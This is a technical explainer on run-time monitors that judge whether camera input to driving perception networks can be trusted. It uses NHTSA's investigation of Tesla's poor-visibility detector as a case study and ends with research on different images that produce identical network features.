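# Monitoring the input data of perception systems that learn their own features

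## What a perception system takes in and why learned features are hard to check

A perception system turns sensor data into statements about the world. In a car, it takes camera images or lidar scans (distance readings from a laser) and detects lane edges, vehicles and pedestrians. In a hospital, it may take a chest X-ray and detect signs of disease. Most perception systems now use deep neural networks, which learn from examples how to turn raw data into an answer. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, warn that accuracy drops when new data stop resembling those examples, and a robot outdoors will encounter many conditions missing from its training data. Engineers therefore add an input monitor, a component that checks, while the system runs, whether the current input can be trusted.

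*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a car whose controller would be safe if perception were perfect, but which can still leave its lane when fog causes the network to estimate the wrong lane position. No component on board has the true position to compare with the estimate, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, see this lack of access to the true state as the main difference from ordinary software monitoring, where the monitor can usually read the state it has to check.

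### One frame, from pixels to steering

Take a single colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels from a camera behind a windscreen. To the computer it is a list of 921,600 numbers, three for each of 307,200 pixels. Call this list x. The first part of the network, the feature extractor Φ, turns x into another list of numbers z, the features. The remaining part Ψ turns z into the output y, which might be a box around a car or a steering command:

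z = Φ(x), y = Ψ(z)

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) use this scheme in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* to show which parts of a perception system a monitor can check.

- At the input x, the monitor has everything the camera recorded but no information about what the network will make of it.
- At the features z, it has the numbers on which the network bases its answer.
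- At the output y, it has the result itself and little else.

All three count as input monitoring here, provided the verdict is about whether to trust the input.

The output y can contain very little information. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an NVIDIA network trained to steer from one camera. Five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, do most of the feature extraction, and three more layers reduce the result to one number, the inverse of the turning radius. A useless frame can still produce an ordinary steering value. The boundary between Φ and Ψ is also partly a convention. According to the paper, training the network as a whole leaves no clean break between extractor and controller, so anyone who wants to monitor z has to choose a layer.

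### Quantities with names and quantities without

Before learned features became common, engineers designed the features themselves. For example, the program in *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (Aly, 2014) first converts the camera image into a view from above, where lane markings become vertical, parallel lines. It then applies a filter tuned to bright stripes about 3 inches wide and 1 metre long, keeps the strongest 2.5% of the responses and fits lines and curves to them. Finally, it checks the curves, replacing any that are very short or very bent and rejecting any that run far from vertical.

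Each of these quantities has a name, and an engineer can set a limit on it and say what a breach means. The program still makes mistakes. On 1,224 hand-labelled frames it found 96% of the boundaries of the car's own lane, but in one clip false detections reached 38%, mostly because it detected the kerb as a painted line. The 2.5% rule also keeps something from every image, even one without lanes, so the later geometric checks have to reject the false candidates. But Aly could say what had gone wrong, and he planned to use colour as a property that might fix it.

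NVIDIA's network has no such list, because its builders wanted to avoid features that people had chosen in advance, such as lane markings or guard rails. They used only the human driver's steering angle as the training signal. When they plotted the activity of the first layers, they could see the outline of an unpaved road, while a picture of a forest produced mostly noise. These plots are good evidence that the network had learned to find roads, but they are much less useful for setting a limit on any individual feature.

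Even a limit that worked might stop working after the network is retrained. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call rules about neuron values "opaque and uninformative" from the standpoint of system safety.

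*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and colleagues, 2018) examines ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, whose methods for detecting software errors include range checks and plausibility checks. According to the paper, range checks work unchanged on learned components. They catch little in this setting, since the pixels of a fogged frame lie between 0 and 255 like those of any other frame. Plausibility checks need at least a partial specification. For example, the paper suggests that if a pedestrian must be under 9 feet tall, software can discard any taller detection. This rule works because height has a meaning at the output, but nobody can write a similar rule for the learned features z.

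### Terms

Writers on monitoring do not use their terms uniformly. These are the senses that matter most for the cases.

| Term | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | How far the sensor data still carry the information the task needs | Low sun washes out the lane markings |
| Safety-relevant input | An input on which a wrong output can contribute to harm, whether or not the input is unusual | A pedestrian steps off the kerb on a clear day |
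| Reference distribution | The statistical record of accepted data, usually training data, with which a monitor compares new inputs | The range of brightness and contrast across 72 hours of recorded driving |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) input | An input unlike those from the training distribution | A night frame reaches a network that learned only from daytime |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The stated conditions under which the system should work | Motorways in daylight, without snow |
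| Threshold | The score beyond which the monitor rejects an input | Reject any frame with a blur score above 0.8 |
| False alarm | Rejecting an input the model would have handled correctly | The monitor rejects a tunnel entrance although the lane output was right |
| Miss | Accepting an input the model gets wrong | The monitor accepts a hazy frame in which the detector overlooks a cyclist |
| AUROC | The probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.9, a random fogged frame outscores a random clear one nine times in ten |

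ODD (operational design domain) and OOD (out-of-distribution) are easy to mix up. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show the difference. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples, because of how the engineers set up the training.

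Dario and colleagues note that the boundaries of an ODD, which specifies operating conditions, need not match those of the training distribution, which describes the data. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues observe that engineers often define the ODD only implicitly, through the data they happened to collect, so the distinction can disappear in practice.

### Four difficulties

There is no specification of a good image for a monitor to check against. For simpler machines, a safety goal can be easy to turn into a check. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit a person. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. A car's emergency brake needs to tell pedestrians from other vehicles, because stopping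 for every object would make the car useless, and raw pixel values are not enough to make that distinction. Salay and colleagues ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and suspect that no complete one exists, so labelled examples take its place. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) conclude in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that monitors therefore fall back on measuring how far a new input lies from the training data.

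General image quality scores did little to fill the gap in a test by Drenkow and Unberath (2025), reported in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network*. They distorted 50,000 photographs in 75 combinations of type and strength, then tried to predict from four standard quality scores whether each of three networks would classify an image correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

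Their explanation is that the score and the network both take x as input but may use different properties of it. Developers tune such scores to match human judgments of picture quality, without considering which properties a given network uses. The images were photographs of everyday objects, so the figures may not transfer to roads. However, *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) reports a similar result for object detection on compressed images and video, with correlations of little more than 0.2. Scores built around the task did far better in both studies, but this approach requires building and validating a new score for the task at hand.

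Pixel differences do not track differences in meaning. The obvious way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the root:

d(x, x′) = √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Small shifts, rotations or crops make the pixel distance between two images large even though the images look alike. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) shows cases where a quite different photograph is closer to the original by this measure than an altered copy is. Blur, by contrast, changes the look of an image a great deal but the pixel distance very little, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) notes.

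This is awkward for driving, because a bump in the road shifts every edge in the frame, while a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 high covers about a thousandth of the frame.

In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) measured how far the output of two networks changed when 2,126 driving images were compressed or replaced with computer-generated versions of the same scenes. Average squared pixel error had a correlation of −0.54 with the object-detection score and −0.56 with the score for labelling each pixel. A distance computed from the features of another neural network had correlations of −0.74 and −0.87. Learned features thus seem to give the better measure, but they are numbers with no named meaning, which makes them hard to check. Both measures also need an undamaged copy of the same scene, which a car on the road doesn't have.

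The extractor discards information. It has to, since NVIDIA's network ends in a single number and a great many different frames must lead to the same steering command. Much of this is desirable: a lane keeper has no use for the colour of the sky. But training rewards the network only for keeping what helps with the task on the training data, and the signs of a dirty lens or thickening fog may be among the things it drops. Suppose two frames x₁ and x₂, one clear and one degraded, produce the same features. Then for any monitor g that reads only z,

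g(Φ(x₁)) = g(Φ(x₂)),

and no choice of g or of threshold will separate them. A monitor at y has the same problem. Experiments have produced near-identical features from clearly different images, an effect known as feature collapse.

Monitoring the input x instead avoids this problem, but a monitor that is itself a network has its own feature extractor. Sena Ferreira and colleagues caution that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the monitor may react to changes that do not affect the main network and miss some that do.

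How unusual an input is does not determine whether it is dangerous. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is hard to say at which step the images became out-of-distribution (OOD). At the first step, the classifier still got most of them right, so a monitor that rejected the whole batch would have raised mostly false alarms.

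Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which is easy when the experimenter knows where each image came from, and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it would catch. Their 54 test scenarios covered images of unknown classes, distorted images and deliberate attacks. In the median case, the detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in the unknown-class scenarios, where it should do best, and it did worse on the other two kinds. The mistakes it missed were on ordinary images. They conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches in a particular model, and therefore by that model's scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

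An input can also be poor in quality without being unusual. NVIDIA's training data included fog, snow, rain, night and glare from a low sun. A foggy frame was therefore not unusual for that network, but the fog could still have hidden the edge of the road.

Not every mistake matters. Sena Ferreira and colleagues contrast a detector that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour, with one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road.

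### False alarms at thirty frames a second

Most monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more bad frames but also rejects more good ones, and at a high frame rate even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. NVIDIA's system ran at 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. If nearly all of them are good, a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 1,080 good frames an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Sena Ferreira and colleagues list a common research measure that sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of good inputs. At the same frame rate, that setting would produce about 5,400 false alarms an hour. AUROC does not show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use, because it does not depend on any threshold.

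Bad frames are also rare, so a single alarm is weak evidence that a frame is bad. Suppose 100 of the 108,000 frames are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 1,079 good frames, so only about one alarm in thirteen is correct.

The car cannot brake at every alarm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution. According to Sena Ferreira and colleagues, the usual responses to an alarm are making an emergency stop, which may be unsafe on a motorway, and handing control to the driver, which is hazardous when there is little time to react.

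For these reasons monitors often accumulate evidence over several frames before they act. One simple rule is to wait for three flags in a row. If false alarms occurred independently in 1% of frames, three in a row would start at about one frame in a million, or roughly once in nine hours of driving. But nearby frames in real video are not independent. Bojarski and colleagues trained on only 10 frames a second because faster sampling gave images that were "highly similar", and whatever causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. The 1,080 false alarms might really be 18 stretches of two seconds each, perhaps under bridges, and the three-in-a-row rule would still raise an alarm in every stretch. Longer windows help, but they delay the response. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car travels 30 metres while a monitor gathers one second of evidence.

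How much that delay matters depends on the cause. Fog or dirt on the lens lasts for minutes, so a monitor has time to compare the most recent stretch of data with a longer one and look for a change. An overturned lorry around a bend may be in view for only a second or two. Guérin and colleagues also give a conceptual argument for windows, which is that OOD can be defined unambiguously for a set of images, as a set on which the model's accuracy falls below a chosen level, but not for a single image.

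### How the surveys sort the methods

In 2021, Rahman and colleagues grouped monitors by the kind of evidence they use: past successes and failures, inconsistencies between outputs, or the network's uncertainty. They also grouped them by the part of the pipeline each one monitors, and later surveys have mostly kept this second scheme.

Sena Ferreira and colleagues separate internal monitors, where the network learns to signal that it may be wrong, from external ones, which engineers can add afterwards. They divide the external ones by whether they read the input, the internal features, the output or another sensor. Schotschneider and colleagues cover only external monitors and group them by whether they use the input, the internal representation, the output or a combination. Dario and colleagues instead sort monitors by purpose, which can be to guard the ODD, the training distribution or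 the model's scope. What a monitor reads does not determine its purpose, since one that reads z can guard either the training distribution or the model's scope.

The surveys are cautious about how well the methods work. Schotschneider and colleagues find that no single monitor covers all the risks, and that input monitors detect obvious anomalies well but have difficulty detecting subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Sena Ferreira and colleagues say that current research supports no firm conclusions about which techniques are effective. They also mention an earlier benchmark in which several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

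## Tesla's detector of poor camera visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla has added an input monitor that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the images and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating FSD crashes in such conditions since October 2024, and the monitor is now the subject of the investigation. Tesla has published very little about how the monitor works, so most of what outsiders know comes from NHTSA's records and its questions to the company.

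### Radar removed, detector added

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. Radar measures an object's distance and closing speed directly, and its radio waves pass through fog and dust that scatter light, so it is a useful check on a camera. If the radar detects something 50 metres ahead and the camera network reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and software can flag the conflict without assessing image quality. A car with only cameras has to assess image quality from the images themselves.

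Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* reports that Tesla removed the radar in May 2021 and quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the decision. He argued that ordinary radar had come to add more noise than information, so cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better still, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek's editor disputes. Musk's first point is reasonable in principle, since a second sensor brings its own errors and software has to decide which sensor to rely on.

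According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" as it began the change in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. NHTSA has since asked for everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already handed over. Electrek guesses that the document shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That may well be true, but the title is weak evidence, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA appears to have read the document.

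### Nine crashes

The investigation began with four crashes that Tesla had reported under a standing order covering all carmakers. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each involved a Tesla that crashed after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian. Using an agency database, CBS News identified the car as a 2021 Model Y and placed the crash in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

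NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure of FSD "to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". By March 2026 the agency had narrowed this to a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A camera system that cannot see through fog may be acceptable if it reliably detects the fog and hands control to the driver in time, and NHTSA is now asking whether Tesla's does.

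On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the degraded visibility or alerted the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

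That last finding shows that in these crashes the perception network and its monitor failed on the same stretch of road, when the monitor was needed. If FSD had kept the vehicle ahead in view, the monitor's failure to warn the driver would have been harmless. Both may have failed because they depended on the same degraded images, and perhaps on the same features, but NHTSA's records do not establish this.

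The detector's miss rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because NHTSA collected them after something had gone wrong and the public file does not show how often the detector warned drivers in time. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which could be used to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole but not for fog or glare. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from finding all crashes with FSD engaged in a uniform way. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

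Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time, but "affected" could mean an earlier alert that still came too late. Tesla does not suggest that the update would have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA's concern covers both the original and updated versions of the detector, although in March 2026 the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

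### What the questions suggest about the monitor

NHTSA's most detailed questions are in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. In it, NHTSA requests the same information about two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA had already read Tesla's earlier answers, so the things it asks about presumably exist, but the questions don't confirm this.

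| NHTSA asks for | This suggests that |
|---|---|
| The sizes of the training, validation and test sets | Each failsafe is a trained model, at least in part |
| The number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust, by condition or "scene tag" | Tesla labels its examples with named conditions |
| The classification threshold and the reasons for any change to it | The model produces a score, and software compares it with a cut-off |
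| Counts of true and false positives and negatives | Tesla can compare the model's verdicts with labelled answers |
| Ten random examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe | Several different conditions can trigger it |

Taken together, the requests most naturally suggest a supervised classifier, a network trained on examples labelled with the right answer, but the letter would also fit a mixture of trained models and hand-written rules. In another request, NHTSA mentions confidence scores and sensor status monitoring as ways the car might recognise an obscured view, and elsewhere it asks Tesla to describe the algorithm.

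The "Ranker" is probably the update that Tesla began in June 2024, because NHTSA wants to know for every crash whether the car had it installed. The name may also be a clue to the method. In machine learning, a ranker usually learns to put examples in order. Shown two frames a and b, of which someone has marked a as the worse, the network gives each a score s, and training raises the value of

P(a worse than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

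Training on comparisons may suit visibility because people can say which of two images is foggier much more easily than they can rate an image's fogginess from 0 to 1. An engineer would still have to choose the score at which the car warns the driver. The name of Tesla's Ranker suggests that it learns from comparisons, but this is a guess.

### How a classifier learns named conditions

The general method is simple enough to describe without Tesla's help. Engineers collect frames from the road, and people or software label each one: clear, fog, glare, dust. A network then learns to produce one score for each label. A common formula turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

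pₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The penalty for each training frame is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. For a fog frame, the penalty is 0.11 if the network assigned fog a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it assigned 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. In the car, software adds the probabilities of the bad conditions and raises an alert when the sum passes a threshold.

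This design eases several of the difficulties described earlier. Labelled examples replace the missing specification. The output refers to a named condition, such as fog, so an engineer can measure how often the network misses it and a driver can understand the warning. Training also leads the network to retain the signs of fog. This advantage is smaller if the classifier takes its features from the driving network and learns only the last step, because the driving network may have discarded some of those signs. Tesla has not disclosed which arrangement it uses.

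The detector can miss conditions that aren't among its training labels. Suppose smoke from a grass fire drifts across the road, and the training data has no label for smoke. The network's probabilities for clear, fog, glare and dust must still add up to 1. If smoke produces features like those of fog, the car warns the driver for a slightly wrong reason, which does no harm. If the features are closer to those of a dull, clear evening, the car gives no warning, and nothing in training penalised the network for that. Giving each condition a separate yes-or-no output doesn't solve the problem, because all the outputs can stay low. NHTSA asks Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, but a test on labelled data cannot fully answer that question.

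Tesla has had similar trouble with a related detector. NHTSA also investigated Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked car without anyone at the wheel, and in some of the crashes the system had failed to detect that something was blocking a camera. Electrek reports from the agency's closing document that Tesla sent out updates in January 2025 to reduce missed blockages caused by snow or condensation, both ordinary conditions. A practical strength of this approach is that engineers can fix a gap once they know about it, but in this case they seem to have acted after cars had already hit things.

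Rare labels are a problem too, even when they are on the list. If 500 of 100,000 test frames show dust, a detector that misses all 500 but gets every other frame right is still 99.5% accurate. NHTSA's request for counts by condition is therefore more useful than a request for overall accuracy would have been. Having few test examples also leaves the miss rate uncertain. If a detector catches all of 20 independent dust examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples and no misses, that limit falls to 0.3%. Frames from a single dusty drive are not independent, so they reduce the uncertainty much less than the same number of independent examples would.

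Labels such as "fog" or "low sun" also describe the cause of poor visibility rather than its effect on the perception network, which is what matters for safety. FSD may still be able to do everything it needs to in thin fog on an empty road, and a low sun that looks unremarkable to a human labeller may make a stopped lorry invisible in the image. Engineers could instead label frames by whether the perception network failed on them, for example by checking whether a car that it lost reappears a second later. The classifier would then learn the boundary of the model scope directly, but its output would no longer name a cause, and engineers would have to repeat the labelling whenever they changed the driving network. NHTSA repeatedly uses the term "scene tags", which suggests that Tesla labels causes, although it may use both kinds of label.

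### Missed fog and needless braking

There is a standard way to choose the threshold. Let p be the probability that the images are too degraded to trust, C_miss the cost of staying silent when they are, and C_false the cost of acting when they are fine. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, that is, when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should act when the probability of poor visibility reaches 1%. If a miss is 9 times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. The ratio depends on what the car does when it acts. A needless message distracts the driver a little, but needless braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, so braking calls for a higher threshold. A sensible design might warn the driver early and slow down only when the evidence is stronger. The formula also assumes that one in ten frames with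 a score of 10% is actually bad, which is hard to verify for rare conditions.

NHTSA evidently knows that Tesla is under pressure to reduce both false and missed detections. It has asked Tesla to list every change made since April 2023 to reduce false detections in reduced visibility and the braking or slowing they caused. For each change, it wants to know the method (moving a threshold, adding data, improving labels), the counts of correct and incorrect outputs, and any trade-off that Tesla observed. If Tesla raised a threshold to stop cars braking for harmless haze, it probably also made the detector slower to respond to real fog. Adding data or correcting labels can reduce both kinds of error, so NHTSA could learn a good deal from the answer about whether Tesla improved the detector or merely traded false detections for late or missed ones.

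Complaints about needless braking were common. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a separate investigation three days before the July letter, counted about 25,900 incident reports and no crashes for 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Those reports concern unexpected braking in general, so they don't show that a visibility detector was at fault. They do show why a carmaker would want fewer false alarms, because drivers notice and report needless braking, whereas a missed degradation goes unnoticed until something is in the way.

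### The alert is part of the monitor

FSD leaves the response to the driver, so a correct warning helps only once the driver notices it and acts. At 25 metres a second (90 km/h) on a dry road, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 37.5 metres before touching the brake, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 45 metres. If the detector needs one second of frames to reach a decision, the car travels a further 25 metres, for a total of about 107.

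If a stopped car in fog becomes visible only at 60 metres, an alert at that moment comes too late. The driver starts to brake with 22.5 metres left and hits the car at about 63 km/h. The detector therefore has to respond to the fog itself, well before there is an obstacle to detect. An alert immediately before a crash, as NHTSA describes, may mean that the system responded only after it had lost a usable view of the road. For each condition, NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the car takes to recognise the problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide and to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off.

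According to the July letter, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking at a mirror or a phone won't notice the alert until they look at the screen. The change therefore appears to have weakened the monitor, even if the detector stayed the same.

The change may be defensible. Drivers learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong, and a quieter alert does less harm when it is false, so Tesla could have used the change to warn earlier and more often. It is not known whether it did. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the reasons, the metrics and any tests of how well drivers recognised the new alert. It has also asked whether drivers can swipe such alerts away.

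### Tesla's position

When the investigation opened, ABC News noted in *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* that Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that the human driver must be ready to intervene at all times. On this view, a driver who meets fog can see it and should take over, with or without an alert.

The argument has some force, but it assumes that the driver can tell when the cameras are impaired. A person with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road quite well while the sun blinds a camera behind the windscreen. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. In its first letter, NHTSA treated this as a matter of the operational design domain (ODD), since drivers may not have realised that they were responsible for choosing where and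 when to use the system. Tesla's publicity has not made the system's limits clearer. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate, including a post from the company that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from Musk that it "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla's technical answer to glare is a method it calls direct photon counting. According to the NHTSA record that closed the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that the method was a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The public records do not explain how it works. The name suggests that the network receives something close to the camera chip's raw light measurements, without the processing that normally turns them into a picture for human eyes. That processing compresses very bright and very dark areas, so skipping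 it could well preserve details that would otherwise be lost, such as a car beside a low sun.

Photon counting could not recover detail where light has driven a pixel to its maximum value. It would do less for fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens, so these would still reduce visibility even if glare were eliminated. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that the company gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting that July, including data captured in low visibility, and asked the agency to keep the marked contents confidential.

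A better camera signal can also make the monitor less accurate. If engineers set a threshold using processed images and the network then starts to receive raw measurements, the same fog may produce a different score, and the old threshold would correspond to a different level of visibility. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe thresholds because of photon counting.

### Rules, and where the case stands

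Two international documents bear on the question but do not settle it. ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. It calls for the manufacturer to look for such conditions and reduce the risk, but it does not prescribe a particular detector. The manufacturer could also add a sensor or restrict where the system may operate. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance of this kind in the countries that apply it. It mainly requires manufacturers to declare the system's boundaries and keep the driver informed about them. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and NHTSA is proceeding under its general power to investigate safety defects.

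Just Auto describes an engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA can pursue a recall. The agency can also close the case without a recall, and an engineering analysis does not mean it has found a defect. In its records so far, NHTSA refers to an "alleged defect" and to data that "raise concerns".

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the design of the alerts and the changes to reduce needless braking. The answers on training data and thresholds, the colour and chime of the alert, and the detection algorithm were still due in August. By early December no finding, recall or closure had become public.

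Tesla's answers may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. A federal judge has accepted part of Tesla's reasoning in a separate case brought by the Washington Post. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found that software versions and crash narratives qualify as confidential, but was not persuaded that disclosing the ODD data would cause harm.

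## Experiments in which different images produce the same features

If Tesla's visibility detector takes its features from the driving network, it can respond to fog only when those features still carry some sign of it. A very small extractor shows how such a sign can disappear. Suppose the input is three numbers and the extractor adds the first two:

z = x₁ + x₂

The inputs (2, 3, 0), (2, 3, 900) and (400, −395, 0) all give z = 5. The second gives the same result as the first because x₃ is not in the sum, and the third does because the rise in x₁ cancels the fall in x₂. A monitor that measures the distance between these features gets |5 − 5| = 0 for every pair, however far apart the inputs are.

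Let x₃ be the amount of haze in front of the sensor, and suppose that engineers collected all the training data in clear air. Because x₃ was always 0 in training, it could not help predict anything, and an extractor that ignored it did as well as one that used it. On a hazy day, x₁ and x₂ may be wrong, and the monitor does not receive x₃, the only number that would reveal the error.

In this example, the formula shows which directions are lost, and they are the same for every input. Deep networks are harder to inspect because their layers alternate weighted sums with nonlinear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, so a change that disappears in one image may alter the features of another. Many layers also shrink the image by merging or skipping neighbouring pixels. The losses accumulate because two images that produce identical numbers at one layer also do so at every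 later layer. Researchers cannot simply write down which images share a given z, so they have to construct examples.

### Different pictures with identical outputs

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made different images produce the same features, using a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of numbers as long as the image itself, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. A thousand of those numbers are scores for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and only these scores determine the classification. The network misclassified 29.5% of test photographs, compared with 28.7% and 30.4% for two common networks.

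The researchers took the scores from image A and all the ignored numbers from image B, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(scores of A, ignored numbers of B)

The new image looked much like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 categories. To check whether this happened only with reversible networks, the researchers also adjusted images step by step and got a standard network, ResNet-152, to produce nearly the same scores for them as for a different picture.

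A monitor that used only those scores would not detect the change. A monitor at an earlier layer could still detect it, because the reversible network loses no information until its last step. A second classifier trained only on the numbers that the original classifier ignored was more accurate than the original, so the evidence was still in the network.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the usual training penalty, −log p, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, with the pixel's position identifying the digit. A standard network made no errors in training. Once they removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of the digits, although they were as legible as before. When they instead gave each digit its own background texture and then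 shuffled the textures, the error rate was 87.8%, hardly better than guessing.

They also tried an extra penalty for leaving information about the label among the ignored numbers. This cut the reversible network's errors from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. The penalty seems useful for classification, but it does not push the network to retain signs of fog or a dirty lens, because these do not reveal what object is in the picture.

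### Noise with the features of a photograph

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined the layers before the output as well, and tested the results on people. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity as another input at some stage of a network.

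To make one, they recorded the activity A that a photograph produced at a chosen stage. They then started from random noise and changed its pixels over 24,000 steps, leaving the network itself alone, to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the activity produced by the altered noise. They kept the result only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and the two activities matched better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images.

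The researchers generated metamers for 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and truck. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. On unaltered photographs, people in an earlier laboratory pilot were right 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well. On metamers from the latest stages of ten standard networks, accuracy fell to near chance, and many of these images looked like noise. Metamers from early stages still resembled the original photographs.

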